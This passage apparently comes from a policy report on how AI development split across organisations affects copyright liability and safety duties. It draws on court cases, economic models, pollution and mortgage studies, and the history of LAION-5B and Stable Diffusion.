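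The first-instance court judged LAION by its own purpose when it made the copy, not by how others later used the dataset. Judging by later use would be hard on dataset builders, which cannot know who will download their work years later. But the court's approach also means that a rightholder who objects to commercial training has to sue the company that does it, and that company may have made its copies in another country or made none at all.

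In a case brought by the music rights society GEMA against OpenAI, a Munich court held that the general mining exception did not cover song lyrics that a model had memorised, because the lyrics remained in the trained model and served no further mining. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* notes that the court took the first LAION ruling into account. On this reasoning, lawful mining early in a development chain does not make every resulting model lawful, and a company that downloads weights containing a recognisable song may be copying the song.

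### Training abroad: Getty Images v Stability AI

In the UK, the stock photo company Getty Images sued Stability AI over the training of Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and copying elsewhere does not infringe UK copyright. Its remaining argument was that the model was itself an infringing article that Stability had imported into the UK.

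The High Court rejected this argument in November 2025. It accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so a set of weights could in principle be one. But it held that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store or reproduce Getty's works. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim, about early versions of the model that could generate Getty's watermark.

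The High Court and the Munich court reached different conclusions about what a model contains, partly because they had different evidence. GEMA could show that ChatGPT reproduced lyrics nearly word for word. If a rightholder cannot show this and the model was trained abroad, the British ruling leaves little basis for a copyright claim. A UK company could then build a product on the finished model without infringing copyright in the pictures used to train it.

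The British gap depends on where a model is trained and does not require more than one organisation, because an integrated firm can train abroad as easily as a separate laboratory can. The EU tried to prevent the same result through the AI Act. Under Recital 106, anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market should have a copyright policy, wherever the model was trained, but this works only if the model has a provider.

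### American fair use when one party copies and another profits

The United States has no specific exception for text and data mining. Courts decide whether copying is fair use by considering its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original. In January 2024, Moreno reported in *AI Models' Link To Nonprofit Data Raises Fair Use Question* that AI companies were citing the academic purpose of non-profit datasets to defend themselves. One lawyer told Moreno that courts "could go different ways" on whether commercial use of a dataset would defeat that defence. Another thought that how a company used the material would matter more than whether it had paid the non-profit.

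Older precedents support the second lawyer's view. In 1996 a federal appeals court refused to let a commercial copy shop rely on the educational purpose of the students who bought its course packs. In a 2023 dispute over Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince, the Supreme Court held that the same copying can be fair for one purpose but not for another. A non-profit's good purpose should therefore not protect a company that makes its own copies.

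*Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence* (2025) concerned training data that one company had prepared for another. To train a legal search tool, Ross bought thousands of memos from a contractor, LegalEase, whose lawyers had written them with the help of headnotes from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. The court found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes, even though it had bought the data from someone else. It rejected Ross's fair-use defence, largely because Ross was building a competitor to Westlaw. The trial judge allowed an early appeal.

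Two Californian rulings of June 2025 were more favourable to developers. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, the judge held that training a language model on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Some of those books came from Books3, a collection that other people had assembled, but the judge still treated the download as Anthropic's own act. Anthropic later settled the case for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v Meta*, a different judge treated the downloading as a step towards training and found for Meta, mainly because the suing authors had produced too little evidence of harm to their market.

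These rulings share the premise that each defendant answers for the copies it made, so a company cannot rely on a non-profit's defence for its own downloads. However, if a university copies the books and trains the model for research, and a company takes only the weights, the company may have made no copy of any book. The books' authors could accuse it of contributing to the university's infringement, but if the university's copying was fair, there was no infringement to contribute to. None of the three American cases tests this arrangement, because none involved a company that received a finished model from a research body.

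### For and against exempting researchers

Much research could not go ahead under the full set of duties. A doctoral student who trains forty small models to compare ways of removing dangerous behaviour would have to document each one for companies that will never use it. The public would gain almost nothing, because the models never leave the laboratory. The text and data mining exception also protects research that a rightholder might prefer to prevent. If a social media company could use an opt-out to stop scientists from analysing posts on its platform, it could choose who studied it.

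Exempt research can make the commercial part of the chain more transparent. Anyone can search a published dataset for private information or stolen works, while an integrated firm usually keeps its own crawl secret. If a law made non-profits responsible for every later use of their datasets, they might stop publishing them, and companies would collect the same material themselves without disclosing it.

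The objection is that an exemption granted because of who does the work can benefit people who would never have qualified for it. The fine-tuning company in the invented chain could not have trained on opted-out text, yet it can sell a model that a university trained on such text. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company can wait for suitable open models and choose the best one. A company could also fund a research body in the hope of getting such a model, and it would stay within the copyright rules as long as it received the results no earlier than its competitors.

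Each argument seems right about a different stage. The case for the exemption is strong while the work remains research, but much weaker once somebody sells the result. All three of the AI Act's exclusions accordingly end at or before that point. The mining exception has no such cutoff. Under the Hamburg court's approach, a copy that was lawful when LAION made it does not become unlawful because a company later profits from the dataset.

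### How far copyright cases apply to safety duties

Copyright disputes are the closest thing to case law on divided AI development. In these disputes, judges examine each organisation's own acts and purposes, and they are reluctant to hold one organisation responsible for what an unrelated party did later. A court might well reason the same way if it had to decide whether the university lab's release was commercial, or whether its model served only research.

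The rulings also affect one of the four duties in Article 53, the duty to have a copyright policy. The opt-outs that a provider's policy must respect are those under Article 4 of the copyright directive, which do not bind a research body that mines under Article 3. The university lab could therefore have a compliant policy and still train on the 1.5 trillion reserved tokens.

Safety duties otherwise differ in kind from copyright liability, which depends on whether somebody made a copy without permission, not on who supplied or trained a model. The outcome of a copyright case therefore does not determine whether a company owes a risk assessment. LAION won in Hamburg without having to show that it had documented its dataset well or checked it for harmful content, because neither mining exception requires this.

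Copyright and safety duties also differ in who can enforce them. Kneschke could find his photograph in LAION's dataset and sue. An applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects is unlikely to discover that nobody documented the model behind it. The lack of similar cases about safety duties is therefore poor evidence that companies are meeting them.

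## What economic theory and other industries suggest

Few courts have ruled on safety duties in AI development, so predictions about how organisations behave when they share responsibility rest mostly on theory and evidence from other industries.

### Many hands and limited sight

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later listed this problem as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits those barriers for systems that learn from data, and argues that any framework has to settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances.

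Suppose the job-screening app in the invented chain rejects too many older applicants. The non-profit's web pages contained stereotypes about age, and the university lab did not filter them out. The fine-tuning company's employment records came from firms that rarely hired anyone over 50, and the app company set a high cut-off score. Each contribution might have been harmless without the others. An integrated firm would also have divided this work among separate teams, but its managers could order every team to hand over its records, and a rejected applicant would have only one company to sue.

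The problem of many hands can arise even where the law assigns responsibility. A statute can make the app company responsible for the tool even though three other organisations helped cause the fault.

*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) added the idea of an accountability horizon, the point beyond which an organisation cannot see who else is in its supply chain or what they do. The app company knows the fine-tuning company and may know which open model it used, but probably doesn't know who filtered the data. The lab, in turn, does not know who has downloaded its weights.

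*Position is Power* (2025) applies this idea to system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a language model before a user types anything. Each organisation in the chain can add instructions but sees only its own. If the fine-tuning company tells the model to favour steady employment and the app company tells it to be strict about career breaks, the app may penalise returning parents more heavily than either company intended.

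*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why organisations fail to pass on information about risks. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential or may not know that it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when components from different suppliers interact. A duty to document can overcome confidentiality, but it cannot make a supplier disclose a problem that nobody has found. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the regulated business that uses the AI, and give suppliers a share that reflects their contribution, knowledge and control.

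These ideas concern what organisations can know. Economists have mostly studied money, so interviews with engineers and laboratory games about delegation are better places to look for evidence on whether people also take less care when others share the work.

### Firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that a firm has too little reason to be careful if it could not pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a firm with assets A could cause harm H, and that spending x on care reduces the probability of harm to p(x). If the firm must pay for any harm it causes, it chooses x to minimise

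x + p(x) × min(A, H)

A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so if the harm it could cause exceeds its assets, it takes only as much care as it would if the harm equalled those assets. The victims bear the rest of the loss.

For example, suppose a faulty hiring tool could cause $100 million of harm. An integrated firm with $500 million in assets could sell the tool itself, or through a subsidiary that has $10 million and whose debts the parent does not have to pay. The seller can choose between three levels of testing:

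| Testing | Cost | Chance of harm | Expected total cost, integrated firm | Expected total cost, subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 4% | $4 million | $0.4 million |
| Basic | $0.1 million | 2% | $2.1 million | $0.3 million |
| Full | $1 million | 0.5% | $1.5 million | $1.05 million |

The integrated firm chooses full testing because that option has the lowest expected total cost. The subsidiary chooses basic testing, which makes harm four times as likely. If harm occurs, the victims recover at most $10 million of their $100 million loss. The subsidiary would need more than $60 million in assets before full testing became its cheapest option.

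Whether a firm tests fully depends on the liability rule as well as its assets. Suppose the law excused any firm that had done full testing. The firm could then avoid all liability by spending $1 million on testing, and would do so if it had more than $45 million in assets. A firm with $50 million would therefore test fully under this rule, but not under strict liability, which would make it pay for all harm it caused. Shavell found more generally that a negligence rule (liability only for carelessness) keeps some poorly funded firms careful when strict liability does not.

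The calculation leaves out some reasons a company might take care. A small company with a promising product may expect future profits worth far more than its current assets, and it could lose those profits if the product fails publicly. Its customers may also require it to carry insurance. But a subsidiary has less to lose if its parent can close and replace it.

An independent start-up with $10 million has the same financial incentive as the subsidiary, even if nobody founded it to avoid liability. The judgment-proof problem also differs from a gap, because a judgment-proof firm has a duty but little reason to fear the penalty. Joint liability, which lets a victim claim the whole loss from any of the organisations responsible, helps only if one of them can pay.

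### A game between a developer and a specialist

A safety rule can also change how much work one company leaves to another, even when both can pay. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a mathematical game. Its players are a regulator, a generalist that develops a general-purpose model, and a specialist that adapts the model for a particular use. They act in this order:

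1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies bargain over how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model and chooses its initial safety level.
4. The specialist adapts the model and can make it safer.
5. The companies receive the revenue and split it as agreed.

If either company refuses to take part, both earn nothing.

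In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. Let g be the generalist's safety level, s the final level and δ the generalist's share of revenue. With the other constants set to 1, the profits are:

generalist: δs − g²

specialist: (1 − δ)s − (s − g)²

The specialist moves last, so solving the game starts with its choice. Without a rule, it adds safety until adding more would cost more than it earns, at (1 − δ)/2. The generalist anticipates this and chooses δ/2. The final safety level is therefore 0.50 however they split the revenue. With equal shares, each company adds 0.25 and makes a profit of 0.1875.

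Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, which is below the product's current level. The generalist can then stop investing in safety, because the specialist must reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market. The specialist stays because it still makes a tiny profit. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

The fall in safety can be larger. With equal shares, the formulas give a fall for any downstream minimum between 0.375 and 0.50, so a badly chosen minimum could reduce safety by up to a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the generalist would lose more revenue than it saved.

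In the worked example by Laufer and colleagues, the companies choose the revenue split that maximises their combined profit. The generalist takes about 88%, the specialist makes no profit, and safety again falls to 0.49. The paper proves that some weak downstream rule will backfire in this version of the game whenever both companies receive part of the revenue.

The table compares several rules, using the paper's formulas and holding the revenue shares equal.

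| Minimum safety level | Generalist's level | Final level | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Generalist 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Generalist 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strong downstream rule raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. With suitable minimum safety levels for both companies, the product is just as safe and each company earns more than it would without regulation. The companies cannot reach this result by informal agreement, because the specialist moves last and would gain by doing less than it promised, whereas regulation makes the promises credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

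Under the same formulas, a single firm in this model with the same costs at each step would choose a safety level of 1.00 without any rule, because it would keep all the revenue from each improvement. Dividing the work halves the safety level, and the pair of minimum levels in the last row restores it to 1.00.

A more complex version lets the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 such games with different rules and revenue shares, and again found that regulation backfired when the downstream minimum was just below the unregulated level.

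### What the game assumes

The result depends on customers paying more for a safer product. If employers could not tell a safe hiring tool from a dangerous one, the generalist would have no commercial reason to invest in safety, so a weak rule could not make it invest less.

The economic model assumes that the specialist can add safety but never remove it, although fine-tuning a real AI model can also remove its safeguards. It also assumes that the specialist can make up for anything the generalist leaves undone, at a cost the generalist can predict. This may be realistic for adding a content filter, but a fine-tuning company cannot re-filter 15 trillion tokens after another organisation has trained on them. If the specialist could not comply and had to leave the market, the generalist would lose its revenue too, and so would have a reason to keep investing in safety.

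The regulator also measures safety accurately and enforces its rules strictly. Authorities that rely on documents written by the companies are far from being able to do this.

The constants in these examples are round numbers, not estimates from real companies, so the game shows that a weak downstream rule can backfire but not how often it would. The concern applies when a commercial developer earns money from app companies and only the app companies have to meet a safety standard. The hiring duties in Colorado and South Korea fall largely on the company that sells the tool, and the EU Act doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models below the systemic-risk tier.

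### Parent companies and toxic waste

A 1998 court ruling created a natural experiment in industrial pollution, though no comparable one exists for AI. The American Superfund law makes the "owners or operators" of toxic sites pay for cleaning them up. Before the ruling, some federal appeals courts held a parent company liable as an operator if it controlled its subsidiary or had the power to. Others held it liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself.

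The ruling gave parent companies stronger protection in seven of the eleven court circuits studied and changed little in the other four. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) used this difference to test whether protection leads to more pollution. It compared how emissions changed in the two groups of circuits, using data on the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. The main analysis compared plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals.

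Toxic releases into the ground rose by 5–9% at the affected plants, relative to the others, in the five years after the ruling. Akey and Appel give the same range in the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2021. Several other results suggest that the plants were taking less care:

- Plants became 15–17% less likely to reduce pollution by changing their production processes.
- Output and employment did not change noticeably, so the plants were not polluting more because they were producing more.
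- The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay, as the judgment-proof theory predicts.
- Plants without a parent company showed no increase.

Investors also seem to have valued the protection. Shares in parent companies with many affected plants rose by about 1% more than others around the Supreme Court's hearing, though there was no further difference when the Court announced its decision.

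The size of the pollution increase is disputed. About 85% of the observations show no ground pollution, and zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. On that scale, a plant's increase from zero to one pound of waste counts as much as an increase from 1,000 pounds to 2,001.

Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, argue that estimates made this way have no natural meaning and can even have the wrong sign. They re-analysed the same data with Poisson regression, which models average emissions directly and can handle zeros. The estimated effect changed from 0.047 (standard error 0.014) to −0.050 (standard error 0.138).

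This weakens the original finding but does not refute it. The Poisson estimate is so imprecise that its 95% confidence interval, from a fall of about 27% to a rise of about 25%, includes the whole original range. Cohn and colleagues also re-estimated only the simplest of the original comparisons, not the main analysis of plants with the same parent.

Poisson regression is not always the best replacement either. *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance* (Capponi and Qu, 2025) found that it can perform poorly when data contain many zeros and vary much more for some observations than for others. The paper's preferred method, which chooses an estimator to suit each dataset, reduced prediction errors by 50–90% in some tests. Capponi and Qu applied it to data such as patents and credit ratings, so the best estimate for the pollution data remains unknown.

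This criticism applies less to the evidence on pollution controls, which records whether a plant adopted a control, not the logarithm of a quantity. Together with the results for plants without parent companies, this evidence makes it plausible that the ruling reduced the care taken to prevent pollution. But the 5–9% figure is too uncertain to use as a forecast for another industry.

The study also doesn't show whether companies create subsidiaries for legal protection, because the companies it covers already had subsidiaries when the Court changed the rule. The results only concern how a protected subsidiary behaves.

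### Small firms in hazardous industries

*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) argues that large companies have an incentive to avoid liability by leaving hazardous work to small ones. Diseases such as cancer can appear decades after a worker's exposure to a dangerous substance, and by then a small company may have closed or may have too little money to pay compensation.

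Ringleb and Wiggins found that between 1967 and 1980, the number of small firms grew faster in American industries where workers faced greater long-term hazards. They estimated that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by roughly 20%.

Of the three studies, this one is the most relevant to whether organisations divide work to escape responsibility, but it is also the easiest to challenge, because hazardous industries differ from safer ones in many ways besides liability. New technology may have made their small plants cheaper to run, or safety regulators may have inspected small employers less often. Either could have increased the number of small firms without anyone trying to avoid a lawsuit.

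Later research used stronger evidence. Akey and Appel compared plants that belonged to the same parent company before and after a change in the law, whereas a comparison between industries has no such control. A count of new firms also cannot distinguish avoidance, in which a large manufacturer moves its dangerous work into a new firm, from independent founders responding to an opportunity.

### Lenders that sell their loans

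Before the 2008 financial crisis, many American lenders sold the mortgages they issued. Investors bought the loans in bundles and bore most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying. A lender that expected to sell a loan therefore had less reason to check the borrower carefully.

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) used data on more than a million loans to test whether lenders check borrowers less thoroughly when they expect to sell the loans. Investors followed a rule of thumb that favoured borrowers with a credit score of at least 620, so a lender could sell a loan more easily if the borrower scored 621 rather than 619, although the risk was almost the same. Among loans with little documentation, those just above the cut-off were about 10–25% more likely to default than those just below it, despite the borrowers' slightly better scores.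 Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had checked these borrowers less thoroughly because they expected to sell their loans.

Bubb and Kaufman (2014) disputed this explanation in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*. They argued that lenders had adopted the cut-off because guidelines from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large government-sponsored mortgage companies, called for closer checks on applicants below 620. If so, the jump in defaults at 620 is evidence that careful checks reduce defaults, but not that selling loans made lenders careless. Keys, Seru and Vig had defended the original interpretation in 2012 with data on a wider range of mortgages.

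Both sides accept that lenders screened borrowers differently above and below the cut-off and that this affected defaults. They disagree about whether lenders did this because they might sell the loans. Despite its fame, the study is therefore only suggestive evidence that companies take less care with products they pass on.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The pollution study is most relevant to AI companies under common ownership. A large developer could sell a risky model through a poorly funded subsidiary, which would probably take less care than its parent. Rules that pool affiliates' revenue, like California's, already limit the benefits of this arrangement.

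Many links between AI organisations do not involve ownership. Cen and colleagues distinguished ownership and control from investment, partnership and the supply of models, data or computing power, and found that supply relationships and partnerships were very common. Their map cannot show what proportion of AI products come from chains with a common owner, because the search began with 36 large model developers and could not include private deals. Akey and Appel counted a company as a parent only if it held at least half of the voting shares, so their results do not directly apply to a cloud provider that owns a minority stake in a laboratory and also sells it computing power.

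The mortgage study is a better comparison when one company sells another a dataset or model that the buyer cannot easily check. A data supplier may know that it ignored websites' opt-outs or copied half its examples from another model, while the buyer sees only the finished files. The supplier has less reason to be careful if the buyer bears the consequences. Keys and colleagues found the effect among poorly documented loans, which gives some support to laws that require documentation but does not prove that such laws would work for AI.

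All these comparisons fit open-weight models less well. The university lab in the invented chain gives its model away. It does not own the fine-tuning company and may never learn that it exists. The lab has not shifted its own risk to the company the way a manufacturer does when it hands dangerous work to a small contractor. The company may have chosen the model simply because it was good and free.

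In the game between the generalist and the specialist, a generalist that gives its model away receives no share of revenue, so it invests nothing in safety whether or not the specialist faces a rule. A weak downstream rule therefore cannot make it invest less. Yet the makers of Apertus, who also gave their models away, put considerable work into documentation and legal compliance. The game cannot account for this because organisations in it care only about revenue, while universities also respond to their funders, their reputations and the customs of open science.

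Buyers of mortgage bundles could not interview the borrowers, but anyone can download an open-weight model and test it before building a product. A careful app company can therefore discover some of the lab's mistakes, though not those that can be found only in the lab's records.

Open weights may still make the judgment-proof problem more common. Training a capable model requires a lot of money, so an integrated developer usually has assets to lose. A company that starts from free weights can sell a similar product with very little money of its own. If the product causes serious harm, the seller may be unable to pay, and so may the lab that released the weights, even if the law holds the lab responsible. A rich company that builds on the same weights, however, has good reason to test them thoroughly, because victims can recover their losses from it.

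The theory of judgment-proof firms concerns payment after harm, whereas many AI laws require work in advance, such as a risk assessment or a training-data summary. A regulator can demand a document from a company with $10 million as easily as from one with $500 million. A fine may not deter the poorer company, but an order to withdraw its product would threaten its whole business. Lack of money therefore matters less where an authority checks the work and can keep an unsafe product off the market, but the authority can check the work only if the law requires somebody to do it.

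## Non-profit datasets that ended up in commercial models

The dataset non-profit and the university lab in the invented chain closely resemble organisations behind Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022. LAION, the Hamburg association that later won the photographer's copyright case, supplied the data. Researchers at a university and a small company developed the model, and the British start-up Stability AI paid for the computing and sold access to the model.

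### From LAION-5B to DreamStudio

LAION grew out of a chat server for AI enthusiasts in 2021. Its co-founder Christoph Schuhmann, a high school teacher, told Bloomberg in a profile republished by Gulf News that it would be bad for society if two or three companies controlled the technology. The team members were volunteers, and Hugging Face made a one-off donation in 2021. Then Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, joined the chat and offered to cover computing costs without conditions. The team thought he was a crank until it got access to chips that would have cost $9,000 or $10,000 to rent.

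*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 5.85 billion captioned links to images, taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers started with 50 billion images, used an OpenAI model to score how well each caption matched its image, and removed the poor matches, about 90% of the total. The filtering ran from September 2021 to January 2022, and LAION published the dataset on 31 March 2022. Because the dataset doesn't include the images themselves, anyone who trains on it has to download them first.

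The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) gives the fullest account of how Stable Diffusion was developed. Robin Rombach and other members of CompVis, a research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU), designed the model with Patrick Esser of the company Runway. Stability gave Rombach and a colleague access to computers it rented from Amazon. CompVis's *Stable Diffusion v1 Model Card* reports that training took 150,000 chip-hours, which Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, valued at about $600,000 at market prices.

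CompVis published the weights on its own pages around 22 August 2022. At the same time, Stability opened DreamStudio, a commercial website where people could use the model without downloading it. By October DreamStudio had more than 1.5 million users, and Stability had raised $101 million, according to iiab.live's *Stable Diffusion*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. Rombach joined Stability that autumn. In November the company released version 2.0, which it had trained from scratch, under its own name. From then on, only the data came from outside the company.

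### The duties that existed in 2022

| Step | Who did it | Who paid | Law that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the dataset | LAION | Volunteers, Hugging Face, Mostaque | Copyright, data protection, criminal law on abuse images |
| Training version 1 | CompVis and Runway researchers | Stability | The same, because training requires copies of the images |
| Publishing the weights | CompVis | Stability, which also publicised the release | General law on copyright and trade marks |
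| Selling access | Stability | Users and investors | The same, plus consumer law |

No law in force required any of these organisations to assess the model's risks or describe its training data, and the EU AI Act was still a draft. Schuhmann and colleagues asked the University of Washington about ethical review, and its human subjects office said the project needed none because the data were public and the researchers did not intervene with the people shown. The conference that accepted the paper also reviewed its ethics and found no serious issues.

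In 2022, a single firm that had done all of this work would have had no AI-specific safety or transparency duties either, so dividing the work did not remove any.

The organisations relied on warnings instead. LAION warned in its documentation that "under no circumstance" should anyone put models into production using the dataset as it is, but licensed it for commercial use. CompVis advised against using its weights in products without additional safety mechanisms, but also licensed them for commercial use. Each organisation left the safety work to the next, and Stability, the last, had no legal duty to do it.

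Version 1 might fall outside the EU's current provider duties even if one firm had made it, because it took relatively little compute to train. The chips it used can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, which is fairly typical, 150,000 chip-hours comes to about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, below the European Commission's 10^23 rule of thumb.

Dividing the work between organisations did affect liability for infringement. Getty argued that Stability was responsible for the version 1 weights on CompVis's pages. The judge disagreed, because funding, commissioning or even procuring somebody else's act does not make a company directly liable for infringing copyright or trade marks. Getty had expressly dropped the argument that Stability was jointly liable, so the court did not rule on it.

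An integrated firm that published the same weights could not have used this defence. But the defence had limited practical benefit for Stability, because the company was still responsible for the version 1 models on its own services, and Getty's copyright claim failed even for the later models that Stability released itself.

### Child abuse images in the dataset

On 20 December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse images. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined four methods:

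- PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that recognises known abuse images by a kind of fingerprint, even if someone has altered them slightly;
- cryptographic hashes, which find only exact copies of known files;
- a search for images that closely resembled the ones already found;
- software classifiers that estimate whether an image is likely to be abusive.

According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers reported matches to the American clearing house for child abuse material without looking at the images themselves, and a Canadian child protection centre confirmed the matches where possible.

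Thiel counted 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000, or roughly one image for every 5.8 million entries. This is probably an undercount, because many links had stopped working by 2023 and fingerprints identify only images that authorities already know. According to Fortune (2023), even this small share can help a model produce realistic images of abuse.

LAION had tried to remove illegal content before publication, using an AI model's numerical descriptions of the images. It did not check the images against databases of known abuse images, a step Stanford now recommends. LAION's leaders seem to have known of the danger, since a 404 Media article preserved by the AI Incident Database reported that they had discussed in public chats the possibility of collecting such images. Even so, Schuhmann told Bloomberg in April 2023 that he knew of no child nudity in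 the dataset, though he admitted he had not reviewed it in great depth.

The teams that trained models could also have found the images, since they had to download them. Abuse images are illegal in the United States and most other countries, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023), but the offence usually depends on knowing that you have them. A team that never checked was therefore in a safer legal position than one that checked and did nothing. The same would be true of a firm that both collected the data and trained the model.

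LAION took its datasets offline when the report appeared. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. It had worked with child protection organisations to remove 2,236 links, including 1,008 from the Stanford report. The removal did not affect copies of the original that other people had already downloaded. Stanford had warned that an open dataset is difficult to clean or stop from spreading when no central body hosts it.

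Models already trained on the images were harder to fix, because a trained model does not contain its pictures as files that can be deleted. TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* quotes expert evidence that LAION-5B takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded, while the version 1 weights fit into 3.44 gigabytes. The sure remedy is to train a new model on clean data and withdraw the old one, but nobody had a legal duty to do that.

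Stability said that it hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion and had taken steps against misuse "since taking over the exclusive development", according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023). That statement did not cover version 1.5, which Runway had released in October 2022 and which Stanford wanted withdrawn unless safeguards were added. Runway removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024, eight months after the report, and called this the planned retirement of an unmaintained research model. By then other people had copies. A single company that developed every version could not have disowned an earlier one in this way, though it could have been just as slow to withdraw it.

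### The "data laundering" argument

Fifteen months before the Stanford report, the American writer and programmer Andy Baio had described the arrangement behind Stable Diffusion as "data laundering". The argument, in an essay of 30 September 2022 called *AI Data Laundering*, rests on four premises:

1. Companies build commercial products on datasets and models made by universities and non-profits.
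2. In some cases, the companies fund this work.
3. A court is more likely to excuse copying by a university or non-profit than the same copying by a company.
4. The company can then profit from the work while questions about copyright and privacy go to the organisations that did it.

Baio concluded that outsourcing data collection and training lets companies avoid accountability and potential legal liability.

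The essay's second example was Make-A-Video, a video generator that Meta had announced the day before. Meta trained it partly on WebVid-10M, a set of 10.7 million captioned clips that University of Oxford researchers had gathered from the stock footage company Shutterstock. Meta also used a dataset of YouTube clips that Microsoft researchers had built. LAION's *Democratizing AI through community organizing* also lists Make-A-Video among the models that used LAION's images.

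Stable Diffusion was indisputably used commercially, as the argument's opening premise requires, since Stability began selling access to it as soon as the weights came out. The case for commercial use is weaker for Make-A-Video, which was a research demonstration when Baio wrote.

Stability's role as a funder is also well documented. It gave LAION a little computing power and, later, hosting, and it paid most of the cost of training version 1. A German supercomputing centre also provided publicly funded computing time for LAION's own experiments. Meta could benefit from WebVid without funding it, because anyone could download the dataset.

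How much a non-profit's research status protects a company depends on what the non-profit hands over. LAION-5B and WebVid-10M consist of links, so a company that trains on them makes its own copies of the linked material and cannot rely on the non-profit's status. The status offers more protection when the company receives finished weights, as with version 1 of Stable Diffusion. It does not apply to the YouTube dataset, which a company built.

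Baio's claim about accountability is only partly right. Getty and a group of artists sued Stability before anyone had sued LAION, so the company with money faced the legal questions first. But the High Court's ruling on the version 1 weights shows that a company can escape part of its liability when a university publishes a model the company paid for.

#### Was it deliberate?

"Laundering" implies that somebody arranged the work this way to escape responsibility. Several facts fit this suspicion. According to Gulf News, Mostaque already wanted to start a business and train its product on LAION's data when he offered to help LAION. In June 2022 he wrote to a potential investor about "our cutting edge open image model" and told Amazon that the CompVis team was part of "team stability now". Richard Vencu, who designed the system that collected LAION-5B, was on Stability's payroll from February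 2022, after the filtering had ended but before LAION published the dataset.

There are also simpler explanations. LAION's founders had their own reasons for wanting open data. One of its organisers said in Helmholtz's *Artificial intelligence for all* (2023) that they wanted a freely available model like OpenAI's DALL-E so that scientists could study it properly. Schuhmann said he had turned down job offers to keep LAION independent. LAION also made the dataset available to everyone, including Stability's competitors, and Google used LAION data for its Imagen model.

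Stability AI openly acknowledged its part in the model. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits Esser and Rombach with leading the work and says that the training took place on "our" cluster. The judge read the emails and chats as exchanges between collaborators and found that they did not show Stability controlling the release.

One message comes closer to a plan for separating the parties. Two weeks before the public release, a Hugging Face engineer suggested in a group chat giving the academic model a different name from Stability's service, so that critics would be less likely to blame the service if someone used the unfiltered model to make something horrible. The engineer called this separation "mutually beneficial". But the concern was reputation, the suggestion came from a third company, and the model kept its name.

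The documents show that Stability supported academic and volunteer work because it expected to benefit. They do not show that it chose these partners to escape a duty. CompVis had the best design for the model and Stability had the computers, so Stability could have had the same reasons for working with CompVis even if the law had treated universities and companies identically.

### Books3

Shawn Presser, an independent developer, released Books3 in 2020 without a corporate sponsor. It contained plain-text copies of about 197,000 books from a pirate library, and he released it so that small developers could train on the kind of material OpenAI was using. EleutherAI, then an informal group of volunteers, included Books3 in The Pile, a collection of 22 text datasets, and described its origin in the accompanying paper. Meta used Books3 to train its first LLaMA model.

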